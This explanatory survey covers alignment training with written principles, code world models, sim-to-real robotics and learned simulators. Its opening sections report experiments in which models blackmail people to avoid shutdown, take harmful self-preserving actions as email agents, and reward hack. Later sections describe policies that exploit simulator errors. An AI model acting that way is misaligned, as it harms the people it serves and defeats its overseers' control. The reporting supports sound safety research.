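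In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested whether written principles also change a model's conduct in serious situations that the principles don't mention. They used fictional scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid a shutdown. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The constitution does not mention these scenarios, and the stories were not about blackmail. This is good evidence that principles can carry over to new situations, but the model was still far from following them, since it blackmailed in nearly one case in five.

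Other experiments by the same team suggest that training works better when the examples include reasons for the behavior. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant refused temptations very similar to those in the tests reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked at least as well.

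OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. Researchers trained a model similar to the company's o4-mini on documents about AI systems that behave badly, to see whether it would behave worse. It did so in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model's reasoning training and did not extend to more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which cites evidence that models tend to revert to behaviour they learned in their original training.

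Anthropic did find that its gains survived reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. OpenAI's later training aimed at capabilities. The two results are compatible if the documents' effects last only when later training supports them. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it, which is where Jose and Stastny's documents failed.

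Li and colleagues' main experiment also points to a combined effect. They wrote a specification about self-preservation and tested models as email agents that discover they may be replaced. Training on documents about the specification and then on short example conversations reduced harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced them nearly as much. But the specification dealt directly with the motive under test, so the experiment gives weaker evidence about situations that nobody wrote about than Anthropic's result does.

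### World models written as programs

A language model can also write knowledge as a program, which a computer runs exactly. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) defines a code world model as a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, the reward and whether the episode is over. Like a STRIPS operator, it specifies what an action changes. The program counts as correct if it reproduces every recorded transition, but it may still be wrong about transitions that were not recorded.

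Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) used this approach for ten board, card and bargaining games in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*. They invented four of the games so that the language model could not have seen them. Their agent first collects records of five plays of a game. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads these records and a description of the rules, and writes Python functions for the legal moves, the effect of each move, the score and the end of the game.

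Each recorded move then becomes a test. In Connect Four, for example, the program might leave a disc floating at the top of an empty column. The recorded board shows the disc at the bottom, so the test fails, and Gemini gets the error message and rewrites the code. The system keeps several versions and usually picks one that passes many tests, or one it has seldom revised, to work on next. It stops when a version passes every test or the budget runs out. A conventional search program then chooses each move by simulating 1,000 continuations with the finished code.

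Card games also require a belief about cards the player cannot see, so Gemini writes a second function that proposes a sequence of deals and moves that could have led to what the player has observed. The system runs the sequence through the game program and checks that it produces the same observations. This check shows that the proposed hands are possible, but not that the function proposes them with the right probabilities. Similarly, the robot at the door could know that the door might be open or closed without knowing which was more likely.

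The agent beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of the ten games when Gemini chose its moves directly. Gemini also wrote the agent's programs, so it was more useful for writing rules than for playing. For Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, it took between four and five calls to Gemini on average to produce a program that passed every test. The main failure was gin rummy, where the program still predicted fewer than 80% of new transitions correctly after 500 calls, probably because the scoring has many steps. The agent did well at gin rummy only because Gemini played it so badly.

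When the records left out the hidden information, the function for the bargaining game was right on only 67% of new cases, even though it had passed all its tests.

An accurate program makes planning much easier. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compares ways of planning in a small simulated software project, where the agent scores by shipping work while avoiding bugs and technical debt. A planner that looked three steps ahead with an exact program of the environment scored 7.5, the same as with the environment itself. Random actions scored 3.8, and a planner that used a language model to predict each next state scored 0. The language-model planner could look only two steps ahead because its predictions took 86 seconds per episode, compared with 0.03 seconds for the code.

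### Does the agent need the program?

In those experiments, somebody supplied the rules or the environment was simple. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games, the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Rodionov's *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes a program for each game as it plays. The agent replays all its past moves in the program, fixes any mismatch with the real game and simplifies the code. It can then carry out a plan one step at a time and stop as soon as the game departs from the program's prediction. With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games.

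Rodionov's later paper tests which parts of this design help. All the agents could write and run code, but one had to keep only a written description of the game, while the others also had to maintain a program. The scores, out of 100, reflect how many levels an agent completed and how few actions it needed compared with people new to the game.

| Model and reasoning effort | Description only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and replayed |
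|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

With GPT-5.4, the program alone scored about the same as the description at high effort and four points higher at extra high, but with GPT-5.5 it scored lower at both. The version with replay scored highest every time, but it used about two to three times as many tokens as the description, and its ready-made templates may explain part of its lead. Each agent played each game only once, so chance could account for the smaller differences. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, agents given either the description or the replayed program completed every level. The games were public before that model came out, so they may have been in its training data.

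Replay can only check moves that the agent has already made. In one game, the agent with the replayed program got stuck and scored under 5, while the agent with only a description scored over 90. Rodionov attributes this to tunnel vision in that run, because the same design did much better on the game with other settings.

### Programs for the physical world

People, and the text they write, leave out much of what matters physically, and this problem recurs with robots. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) tested programs that language models wrote for an arm with two joints. The position of the fingertip depends on the angles of both joints, but every comparison method, with three language models, moved the fingertip as if it were a free point, which made planning worse. Fitting the numbers to more data would not have fixed this, because the equation itself was wrong.

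In other cases the model has the right form but lacks a number. In *I changed my mind about world models*, Lorica (2026) reports an experiment from the roboticist Ken Goldberg's group. A language model watched a short video of a robot wiping ink off a metal bar and built a simulation of the task with a standard physics engine. In one trial the real robot pushed the bar over, because the video did not show how heavy it was. This error is easy to correct in a readable model, because someone can weigh the bar and change one number.

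In *Predictive Code Worlds* (2026), the robot's agent writes its expectations as checkable facts. One function turns an observation into named facts, another predicts which of them a movement should change, and a third describes the goal. If a grasp should lift a cup and the cup stays on the table, the agent can identify which prediction failed.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes using formal verification, which proves that a program meets a specification. The proposal has no experimental results yet. A proof about the program also would not show that the program matches the world. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot's model predicts that a shortcut is safe because the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. The verifier would have to mark that route as uncertified until the robot had enough data.

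### Cheap to write, harder to check

XCON's first rules took months to write. A language model can now write a working poker simulator in a few attempts, or generate 56,000 documents about a single idea. This removes much of the work of writing, but the author still has to find out how the text affects the system that uses it.

Some of the difficulty comes from the specifications that developers write for their models. Anthropic generated more than 300,000 questions that force a model to choose between values, and found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities in these specifications. A model will still respond in those cases, but the specification does not determine how.

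A clear rule can also have the wrong effect. Li and colleagues trained one model on a specification that contained only rules, and in 20% of cases it reinterpreted its safety policies to justify harmful actions. Adding more detailed rules reduced the figure to 12%, and explaining the reasons for the rules reduced it to 2%. Text that only describes a behavior can also change it. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that training on documents that discuss Claude's tendency to reward hack can increase or decrease that tendency.

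A program is fairly easy to check, because its predictions can be compared with new observations. Beliefs in a network are harder to check. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that measurement is the core problem, because a language model has a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than a single belief that anyone can look up. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, have started to use implanted beliefs as a measuring tool. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measure how far models act for the sake of reward by training them on documents that assert contrasting claims. A weak result could mean that the model does not seek reward, or only that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

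## What does an agent learn in a hand-built simulator, and what carries over?

A physics simulator is another world model written as a program. It predicts how a robot and its surroundings will move, a fraction of a second at a time. Engineers write the equations of motion and supply the shapes, masses and friction, so a simulator is hand-written knowledge too. But an agent that practises in one can learn skills that nobody knows how to write down, and it can also come to depend on the simulator's mistakes.

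### Practice in parallel

Training usually starts with many simulated copies of the robot in slightly different positions. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports that modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. At each step, the policy, a neural network, takes each copy's sensor readings and outputs an action. The simulator calculates the next state and a reward. After a batch of steps, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that brought more reward than expected become more likely, and the copies continue with the new policy. When the results are good enough, engineers load the network onto the real robot.

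Practice on real equipment is much slower than practice in a simulator. Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* that 200 million frames of an Atari game, a standard amount of training, would take more than 38 days at normal speed on one machine. Unlike a game console, a robot can also fall over or drop things.

People still have to choose the reward. A team at OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*). At each step, the simulated hand earned a reward for bringing the cube closer to its target position. It also got 5 points for reaching the target and lost 20 for dropping the cube.

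The team also had to build a simulated cube, with 26 rigid pieces and 66 joints. At first it was hard to turn, because a slightly misaligned face would lock the others. Real cubes have rounded corners, so the team bevelled the edges of each piece by 1.425 millimetres, and the faces then turned properly.

Access to the simulator's true state also helps with training. During training, a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect. OpenAI gave the critic the cube's exact position and speed, while the policy got only noisy estimates like those from real sensors. This works because the robot doesn't need the critic after training.

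### Four kinds of error

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's performance in the simulator and in the real world. A large reality gap may produce only a small performance gap if the policy can tolerate it. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the performance gap to four kinds of error and applies the same division to software agents.

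*Observation* errors are differences between simulated and real sensor readings. OpenAI trained one network to estimate the cube's orientation from simulated images that all had the same lighting and colours. Its estimates were off by about 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones, about as bad as random guessing.

*Action* errors arise when a command has a different effect on the real machine than on the simulated one. Many simulated motors deliver the requested force instantly, but real ones respond late, and their gears have some play.

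*Transition* errors are mistakes in how the simulator computes what happens next. If the simulated floor has too much friction, a robot may learn to push off so hard that it would slip on a real floor.

*Reward* errors occur when the simulator's score differs from what people want, or depends on something that can't be measured outside the simulator. A simulator can deduct points for every collision because it detects them all. A real robot with no touch sensor on its elbow may not detect that it has hit a shelf, so it could not keep learning from the same reward.

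Zhou and colleagues' experiment shows how much the first two kinds can reduce performance. Their agent learned Atari games in simulation and then played them on a separate computer, using a camera to see the screen and a device that imitated a keyboard. The rules were the same, but its performance fell far below human level. An agent trained directly on the real equipment reached about 49% of human level after 10 million steps.

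Training also tends to produce policies that exploit a simulator's errors. If a bug lets a robot gain speed by pressing its foot into the floor, a policy that happens to do this gets more reward, and the algorithm reinforces the behavior. This is reward hacking that exploits faulty physics instead of a faulty scoring rule. A simulator can therefore be accurate in most situations and still produce a policy that relies on the few where it is wrong.

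### How much a small error can cost

The simulation lemma bounds how far a policy's value in a simulator can differ from its value in the real world. It assumes that the simulator and the real world have the same states and actions, and that the agent sees the full state and follows the same policy in both. Each step brings a reward between 0 and 1. A reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where the discount factor γ is less than 1. A policy's value V is the expected sum of its discounted rewards, which is at most 1/(1 − γ).

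Suppose that in every state, the simulated and real probabilities of the next state differ by at most ε_T, adding up the absolute differences over all possible next states. Suppose also that the simulated rewards are wrong by at most ε_R. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the standard form of the result:

|V(real) − V(simulated)| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

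With γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. If the rewards are correct and ε_T is 0.001, the limit is 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0002 = 4.95, or about 5 points out of 100. If ε_T is 0.01, the limit is about 50 points, even though the simulator misplaces only 0.5% of the probability at each step.

The limit is so large because a wrong transition can occur at any step and affect all later rewards. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the effect of transition errors grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead matter. With γ = 0.9 and the same ε_T of 0.01, the error is at most 0.45 out of a possible 10.

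The standard lemma sets its limit too high because it counts some of the probability of going astray more than once. Lobel and Parr correct this and find the smallest limit that always holds. It is about 4.7 points instead of 5 in the first example, and about 33 instead of 50 in the second.

They also describe a case that reaches the limit, in which a robot earns 1 point per step until it falls, after which it can't get up and earns nothing. In the simulator it never falls, so its value is 100. In reality it has a 1 in 200 chance of falling at each step, which lowers its value to about 67.

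Most errors are less harmful than the lemma assumes, since it takes the largest error in every state and the worst possible consequence each time. A robot that stumbles can often recover, and an error about a situation the robot never meets does not affect its performance. A simulator therefore does not have to be equally accurate everywhere. Aljalbout and colleagues cite experiments in which models that were most accurate around high-reward behaviour led to better control than uniformly accurate models.

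For some simulators, though, the lemma gives no useful limit. If a simulator predicts that a box will slide exactly 10.0 centimetres and it slides 10.1, the predicted and real outcomes have no overlap in probability, so ε_T has its maximum value of 2, just as it would if the box slid a metre. The corrected limit is then 99 points out of 100, even though an error of one millimetre may not matter.

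The lemma also compares one policy in two worlds, while training picks the policy that does best in the simulator. Lobel and Parr show that this policy can score below the best possible policy in the real world by up to twice the lemma's limit, or about 66 points in the second example.

### Measuring the real machine

One way to narrow the gap is system identification, which means measuring the real system and adjusting the simulator until its predictions match. OpenAI sent the same commands to a real robot hand and a simulated one and found that the joints moved differently. In the real robot's fingers, as in human ones, the middle joint bends before the last one, but the simulated fingers bent both by about the same amount. Adjusting the simulator's numbers alone would not have fixed this, as with the two-jointed arm that language models described wrongly, so the team added a simulated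 tendon and pulleys to each finger before fitting the numbers.

When a simulator has the right structure, fitting its parameters can be enough to make it match reality. In *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (2025), a real robot walked well, but its simulated copy gradually fell over with the default motor settings. After the researchers fitted those settings, the simulated robot walked much like the real one.

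But measurements go out of date, as XCON's rules did. Gears wear, motors heat up and batteries weaken. After OpenAI updated its robot hand, it tried an earlier policy for turning a plain block, and the average number of successful turns in a row fell from 18.8 to 4.0. The team suspected that changes to the set-up caused the drop.

### Randomising what nobody can measure

In domain randomisation, engineers give each simulated robot different friction, weights, delays, lighting and sensor noise, hoping that a policy that copes with all of them will also cope with the real world. In terms of Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's formula, they train for a wide range of possible worlds w instead of trying to identify the real one.

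OpenAI used a program to choose how wide the range should be. Training began in a single simulated environment based on measurements of the real hand. From time to time, the program set one property, such as the size of the cube, to the edge of its current range and tested the policy there. The program widened the range if the policy did well and narrowed it if the policy did badly. By the end, the cube's width ranged from 49 to 66 millimetres, and gravity ranged from about 60% to 140% of its real strength.

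The team used the block to compare automatic ranges with ranges set by hand. Both policies trained for about 14 days, and the best possible score was 50 turns in a row. The policy with hand-set ranges averaged 42.5 turns in simulation and 2.7 on the robot, while the one with automatic ranges averaged 40.5 and 13.3. Choosing between them by simulated score would have meant picking the policy that did worse on the robot. With much more training, the automatic method averaged 32 turns on the robot.

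Aljalbout and colleagues recommend checking how well simulated scores correlate with real ones across several policies. For the six policies that OpenAI trained on its new set-up, the correlation is about 0.67, though this figure is rough because each policy had only ten real trials. The simulated score was therefore informative, but it could not replace tests on the robot.

### The Rubik's cube hand

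OpenAI trained and revised its policy for the cube over several months, using 64 graphics processors and 920 computers with 32 processor cores each. The policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience. An ordinary program computed which faces to turn, so the hand only had to carry out the moves.

In ten attempts, the best policy completed a solution with 15 face rotations 60% of the time and one with 26, the most that any cube needs, 20% of the time. These results depended on a special cube with sensors that reported the angle of each face. When cameras were used to estimate the angles instead, the rates fell to 20% and zero, and a motion-capture system still tracked the hand's fingertips. A policy trained with hand-set ranges completed fewer than two moves on average.

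The policy also learned to work out what kind of world it was in. In simulated tests, its first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds, but after many flips it needed about 4. When the team erased its memory partway through, the policy slowed down and then sped up again. The team also trained a small network to judge from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. The network's accuracy was no better than chance at the start of a run but soon passed 80%. The policy had formed a belief about the cube's size without being trained to estimate it, because the information helped it handle the cube.

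### What randomising costs

*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) proves that without such a belief, a policy can lose performance that training cannot recover. Suppose a long stride is worth 4 points more than a short one on a dry floor, and 4 points less on ice. A policy that can't tell the floors apart has to use the same mix of strides on both. However long it trains, it will lose an average of at least 2 points per stride on one of the floors, compared with the best stride for that floor. A policy with memory can detect a slip and shorten its later strides.

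Even policies that can adapt may become too cautious if the randomisation range is very wide. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three choices of range for a walking humanoid by measuring how far its forward speed strayed from the requested speed. The typical error was lowest with carefully chosen ranges, at 0.20 metres per second, compared with 0.27 for wide ranges and 0.35 for narrow ones.

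Wide ranges can also slow training. When OpenAI trained new policies with the ranges fixed from the start, the policies trained on wider ranges took longer to learn. This is one reason the automatic method begins with a single environment.

Randomising a simulator's properties over a wide range does not guarantee that the range includes the real robot, as *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) points out. Engineers may also have randomised the wrong properties. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a humanoid's ankles were too stiff when it first walked outside the simulator, so the researchers made the simulated ground rougher. They had to learn from the real robot that this change was needed. For tasks that need precision, the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) advises engineers to measure the important properties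 as well as they can and randomise only what remains uncertain.

### A racing drone and 50 seconds of flight

A third remedy is to record the simulator's errors and add a correction for them. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues used this method in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) for Swift, a drone that flew through a course of seven gates with only its onboard camera, motion sensors and computer.

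Swift's simulator already modelled the battery's falling voltage and the quirks of the standard flight controller, and the team had fitted its model of air resistance to real flights on the same track. A hundred simulated drones practised in parallel, and the initial training took 50 minutes on a single workstation. The researchers then flew the real drone for about 50 seconds while a motion-capture system recorded its true position.

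They used the recording to make two corrections. The first was to the drone's predicted motion. The program looked up the five most similar recorded moments and averaged the differences between the simulated and real accelerations. The second was to the drone's estimate of its own position, which drifted at high speed as the camera image blurred. This drift varied from flight to flight, so the team fitted a statistical model that could generate many plausible versions of it. They then trained the policy further in the corrected simulator. A second round of flights and corrections made almost no difference.

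Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest time by half a second. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and only two from being slower.

To find out how much the corrections mattered, the team compared Swift with two policies trained in an idealised simulator, one of them with domain randomisation. Both of these policies could complete the course in ideal conditions. With either realistic air resistance or realistic errors in the drone's position, neither finished a lap, while Swift lost only a little time.

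This comparison took place in simulation, and the position errors in the test came from the same model that Swift had trained with. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that this was not entirely fair, so they also gave the other methods that model. The other methods improved, but only Swift finished reliably. The result shows that less than a minute of the right data can help a great deal when a machine flies near its physical limits. It does not rule out randomisation for racing, because the success of randomisation depends heavily on the choice of ranges, as OpenAI's experiments show.

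The corrections fit only one drone on one track. Swift could fail if the lighting changed, and it had not learned to recover from a crash, which human pilots can often do.

### Humanoids in 2026

Recent robots attempt a wider range of tasks, with mixed results. *HUMANO* (2026) trained three models on simulated demonstrations of tasks such as picking an apple and pushing a chair, then tested them on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The best model succeeded in 72.5% of simulated trials and 45% of real ones.

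*RESET* (2026) suggests that how well control programs carry over from simulation can depend as much on the robot as on the simulator. The researchers improved the programs in simulation and ran them on four real robots without changing the code. The three robots with fixed bases succeeded in 88% of trials. The fourth, a G1 humanoid, succeeded in 33%, compared with 84% on the same tasks in simulation. For two of the fixed-base robots, the researchers also recreated each real trial in the simulator, with the objects in the same places. The simulated and real outcomes matched in at least 90% of cases, so the simulator could predict individual results for those two robots.

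Simulated practice can work better than real demonstrations because it can cover more situations. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid had to walk to a table and handle objects. In the standard set-up, training on 100 simulated demonstrations worked about as well as training on 100 real ones. When the researchers moved the robot's starting point, the table and the objects, a model trained on 800 simulated demonstrations with more varied layouts succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 23% for the model trained on 100 real ones. The first model had eight times as much data, but the main reason to use a simulator is that it makes more data easier to produce.

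### Why walking is easier than folding laundry

Walking depends on contact too, but the conditions for carrying over what was learned in simulation are favourable. The robot's own body is the most important object in the simulation, and engineers can measure it in advance. If a foot lands a centimetre off target, the next step can usually make up for it. Aljalbout and colleagues credit massively parallel simulation with very robust walking by four-legged robots on difficult ground and, more recently, with progress in two-legged walking.

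A robot hand must handle objects that nobody has measured, often with little room for error. Real surfaces deform under pressure, and their friction changes with speed. To keep the calculations fast, simulators often treat contact as a few points with simplified friction. A small error in the friction can then determine whether a simulated grip holds or slips. Engineers can use finer time steps and more detailed shapes, but these take more computation, which leaves less for the agent's practice.

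Cloth adds further problems. Most robot simulators assume objects are rigid, so a few numbers give the position of a box. A shirt can take countless shapes, and its folds hide much of it from the camera. Even with a perfect model of fabric, the robot would have to form a belief about the layers it can't see.

The flow of liquids and air can be chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start grows until the prediction is useless. This matters more for a drone in turbulent air than for a robot that only needs to fill a glass, because the robot can predict the water level without predicting the splashes. For many soft or wet materials, recording what they do may be easier than writing adequate equations for them.

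## Can the simulator itself be learned?

Engineers can train a network on recordings to predict how cloth or splashing water will behave, instead of writing equations for it. Each training example contains an observation, the action the agent took and the observation that followed. The network predicts the last of these from the first two, and training adjusts it to reduce the error. Engineers don't have to measure physical properties such as the friction of a towel, but they do need recordings of many towels.

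The trained network can then serve as a simulator. Starting from a real observation, the policy picks an action and the network predicts the next observation. The policy acts on that prediction as if it had come from a camera, and the cycle repeats. If the network also predicts rewards, the agent can learn by reinforcement learning without acting in the real environment.

*DreamTest* (2026) explains how one influential design does this. During training, one part of the model infers a hidden state from what actually happened, and another learns to predict that state without the current observation. Only the second part runs during imagined practice. An agent that practises this way makes one prediction after another with no sensor readings to correct them, unlike the robot at the door, which alternated predictions with readings.

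### Practice inside a learned game

In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed pairing a controller with a learned model. His 2018 paper with David Ha, *World Models*, was the first to make this kind of practice work at scale on images, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The agent in *World Models* has three networks. One compresses each image into a short list of numbers, a second predicts the next list from the current one and the action, and a third chooses the action.

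Ha and Schmidhuber tested the agent in a version of the shooting game Doom, where it had to dodge fireballs. It practised only in the second network's predictions, and its policy then worked in the real game with no further training.

Because the game's future is uncertain, the second network gives probabilities for many possible next states, and the program draws one at random. A setting called the temperature controls how much the draws vary. At low temperatures, the agent found ways of moving that kept the imagined monsters from ever shooting, but these were useless in the real game. Raising the temperature made the learned game less predictable, so such tricks stopped working.

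### Dreamer 4: from recordings to diamonds

Finding a diamond in the video game Minecraft is a much longer task. A player starts with nothing, gathers wood, and makes a series of better tools before digging for diamonds. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an earlier agent that learned to find diamonds by playing the game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) allowed its successor, Dreamer 4, to learn only from recordings. They imposed this limit because a partly trained robot is often unsafe to run in the real world.

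The recordings were 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors, which OpenAI had collected. They include the video, every key press and mouse movement, and a log of events such as mining a block. Training had three stages:

1. **Learning to predict.** One network learned to compress the video frames, and a second learned to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and the player's actions. The second network starts with random noise and turns it into a frame in four passes, which is fast enough to run the imagined game in real time on one graphics processor.
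2. **Learning to imitate.** The researchers added outputs for actions and rewards to the second network. Given one of 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore, it learned to predict what the human player did next and whether the task succeeded.
3. **Practising in imagination.** Each practice run started from a recorded moment. The policy chose actions, the world model predicted the results and the reward output scored them. A further output estimated the rewards that would come after the imagined run ended. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the policy, while the world model stayed fixed.

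Hafner and colleagues then tested the agent in the real game for 1,000 one-hour episodes, each in a new world. They compared it with agents that only imitated the players. One started from scratch, another from Google's pretrained vision-language model Gemma 3, and a third from Dreamer 4's own world model. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained a given item.

| Item | Imitation from scratch | Imitation from Gemma 3 | Imitation from the world model | Dreamer 4, with imagined practice |
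|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to find diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recordings, though it did so in about seven games out of 1,000. Practice inside its world model helped much more with later items than with early ones, where it made little difference. But before any of this practice, learning to predict the video had raised the success rate for an iron pickaxe from 0.6% to 16.9%. So a world model can help an agent even if the agent never uses it as a simulator.

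The agent learned how to do each task, but it also had some hand-written help. During the test, it took its tasks in order from a fixed list of 25 steps, which ran from mining ten logs to mining a diamond.

Most video on the internet does not come with a record of anyone's actions, so Hafner and colleagues tested how much of that record the model needs. They trained it on all the video but only 100 hours of the matching key presses and mouse movements. By two measures of image accuracy, the model gained 85% and 100% of the improvement that the full set of actions would have brought. It could apparently learn how the game works mostly from the video, and needed the actions only to connect the controls to what the video showed.

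### Small errors that build up

Suppose each predicted frame has a 1% chance of a serious mistake, such as a missing block, that later frames never correct. After 100 frames, which is five seconds of Minecraft, only 37% of runs would be free of such mistakes. A hand-built simulator also carries its errors forward, as the simulation lemma describes. But a learned simulator's flawed frames may also look unlike anything in its training data, which makes the next prediction worse.

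People have played inside several learned versions of Minecraft. In Oasis, an earlier model, a player who placed a few blocks soon saw large structures that nobody had built. Players completed 5 of 16 tasks in Oasis and 14 of 16 in Dreamer 4's model. But Dreamer 4's model can use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

One remedy is to add noise to the earlier frames so that the model learns to cope with imperfect input. Hafner and colleagues do this, and they also have the network predict the clean frame directly instead of the usual target, the change that would remove the noise. This, along with a matching change in how training measured errors, cut a standard measure of the difference between generated and real videos from 124 to 57.

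Another remedy is to train the model on its own predictions. Wang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, built a model called 3D World Simulator that predicts robot scenes in three dimensions. In training, it predicts K steps in a row, each from the one before, and the loss is

(1/K) Σ γᵏ⁻¹ ‖ẑₜ₊ₖ − zₜ₊ₖ‖², summed over k from 1 to K.

Here ẑ is the predicted state in compressed form, z is the real one, and γ is 0.95, so an error at the tenth step counts about 63% as much as one at the first. K increases during training. The loss therefore penalizes early mistakes that spoil later predictions, which it would not do if the model always started from real data.

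Researchers can also keep the imagined runs short, but then a run may end before the task succeeds or fails. Dreamer 4 handles this by estimating the rewards that would come after the run ends.

### Policies that exploit the model

Like training in a hand-built simulator, training in a learned one favours any policy that exploits the simulator's errors. Ha and Schmidhuber's harmless monsters are an example. An engineer may find and fix a faulty line of code in a hand-built simulator, but a learned model has no such line. Learned models also tend to be least accurate where they have the least data. Wang and colleagues warn on their project page that the cloth will "look strange" if visitors move the simulated arms to places the training data never covered. A policy that explores freely will also reach such places.

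Dreamer 4 therefore penalizes the agent during practice for straying too far from the imitation policy. This keeps the agent near situations that people recorded, where the predictions are more reliable, but also makes it harder for the agent to discover a strategy unlike anything the human players did.

### A model that has mostly seen success

A model trained on robot recordings may learn that tasks always succeed, because people who collect demonstrations usually keep the successful ones. *MiraBench* (2026), a set of tests for robot world models, gives an example in which a model is told that a robot fails to lift a milk carton, but generates a video of the robot lifting it with no visible flaw. Measuring image quality alone would not reveal the error.

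*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) helps explain this by proving that if the data contain only one action for each situation, a model that ignores the action can fit the data just as well as one that uses it. For example, if every recording of a hand around a cup ends with a firm grip and a lifted cup, a model can fit the recordings without learning what a weak grip would do.

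To fix this, they alter successful demonstrations partway through, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object early. They run each altered version in a simulator or on a real arm to see what happens, since a small change may not cause a failure. They then train the world model further on both the failures and the versions that still succeeded.

After further training on the usual data, one model still rated about 80% of 484 failing action sequences from a simulated benchmark as likely successes. With the altered demonstrations, the figure fell to an average of 38% over four training runs. In tests on a real arm that moved a cup, the model predicted something closer to success for 10 of 30 failures, down from 27.

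A model could also score well on these tests by becoming pessimistic about everything, so Xu and colleagues checked whether the model could tell success from failure. Before the repair, it rated a success higher than a failure about half the time, no better than chance. In the main run, this rose to 74% after the repair, but the share of real successes rated as failures also rose, from 31% to 38%. On the benchmark's longest tasks, the repaired model was still no better than chance.

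The kind of failure mattered too. Training on 140 altered demonstrations widened the gap between the ratings of successes and failures to 0.124, while training on 140 ordinary failures by the robot's own policy widened it only to 0.014. The altered demonstrations start exactly like successes, so they may show more clearly which action caused the failure. But the two sets also covered different types of failure. Better predictions did not improve the robot's own performance, which was about 97% in simulation with or without the repair.

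Dreamer 4 has two protections against the same bias. The researchers used extra recordings of successful tasks to train the policy but not the predictions. They also withheld the agent's task from the part that predicts the next frame, because the model might otherwise have learned to predict that a diamond would appear whenever the agent was told to mine one.

### Elephants on the road

A company that learns a simulator only from its own recordings will have little data on rare events, which are often the ones it most needs to test. In February 2026, the driverless-car company Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that draws on other people's video. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that generates scenes a user can move through. Waymo says Genie 3's training on a very large and varied collection of videos lets the new model show things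 its fleet has never observed, such as a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, and an elephant.

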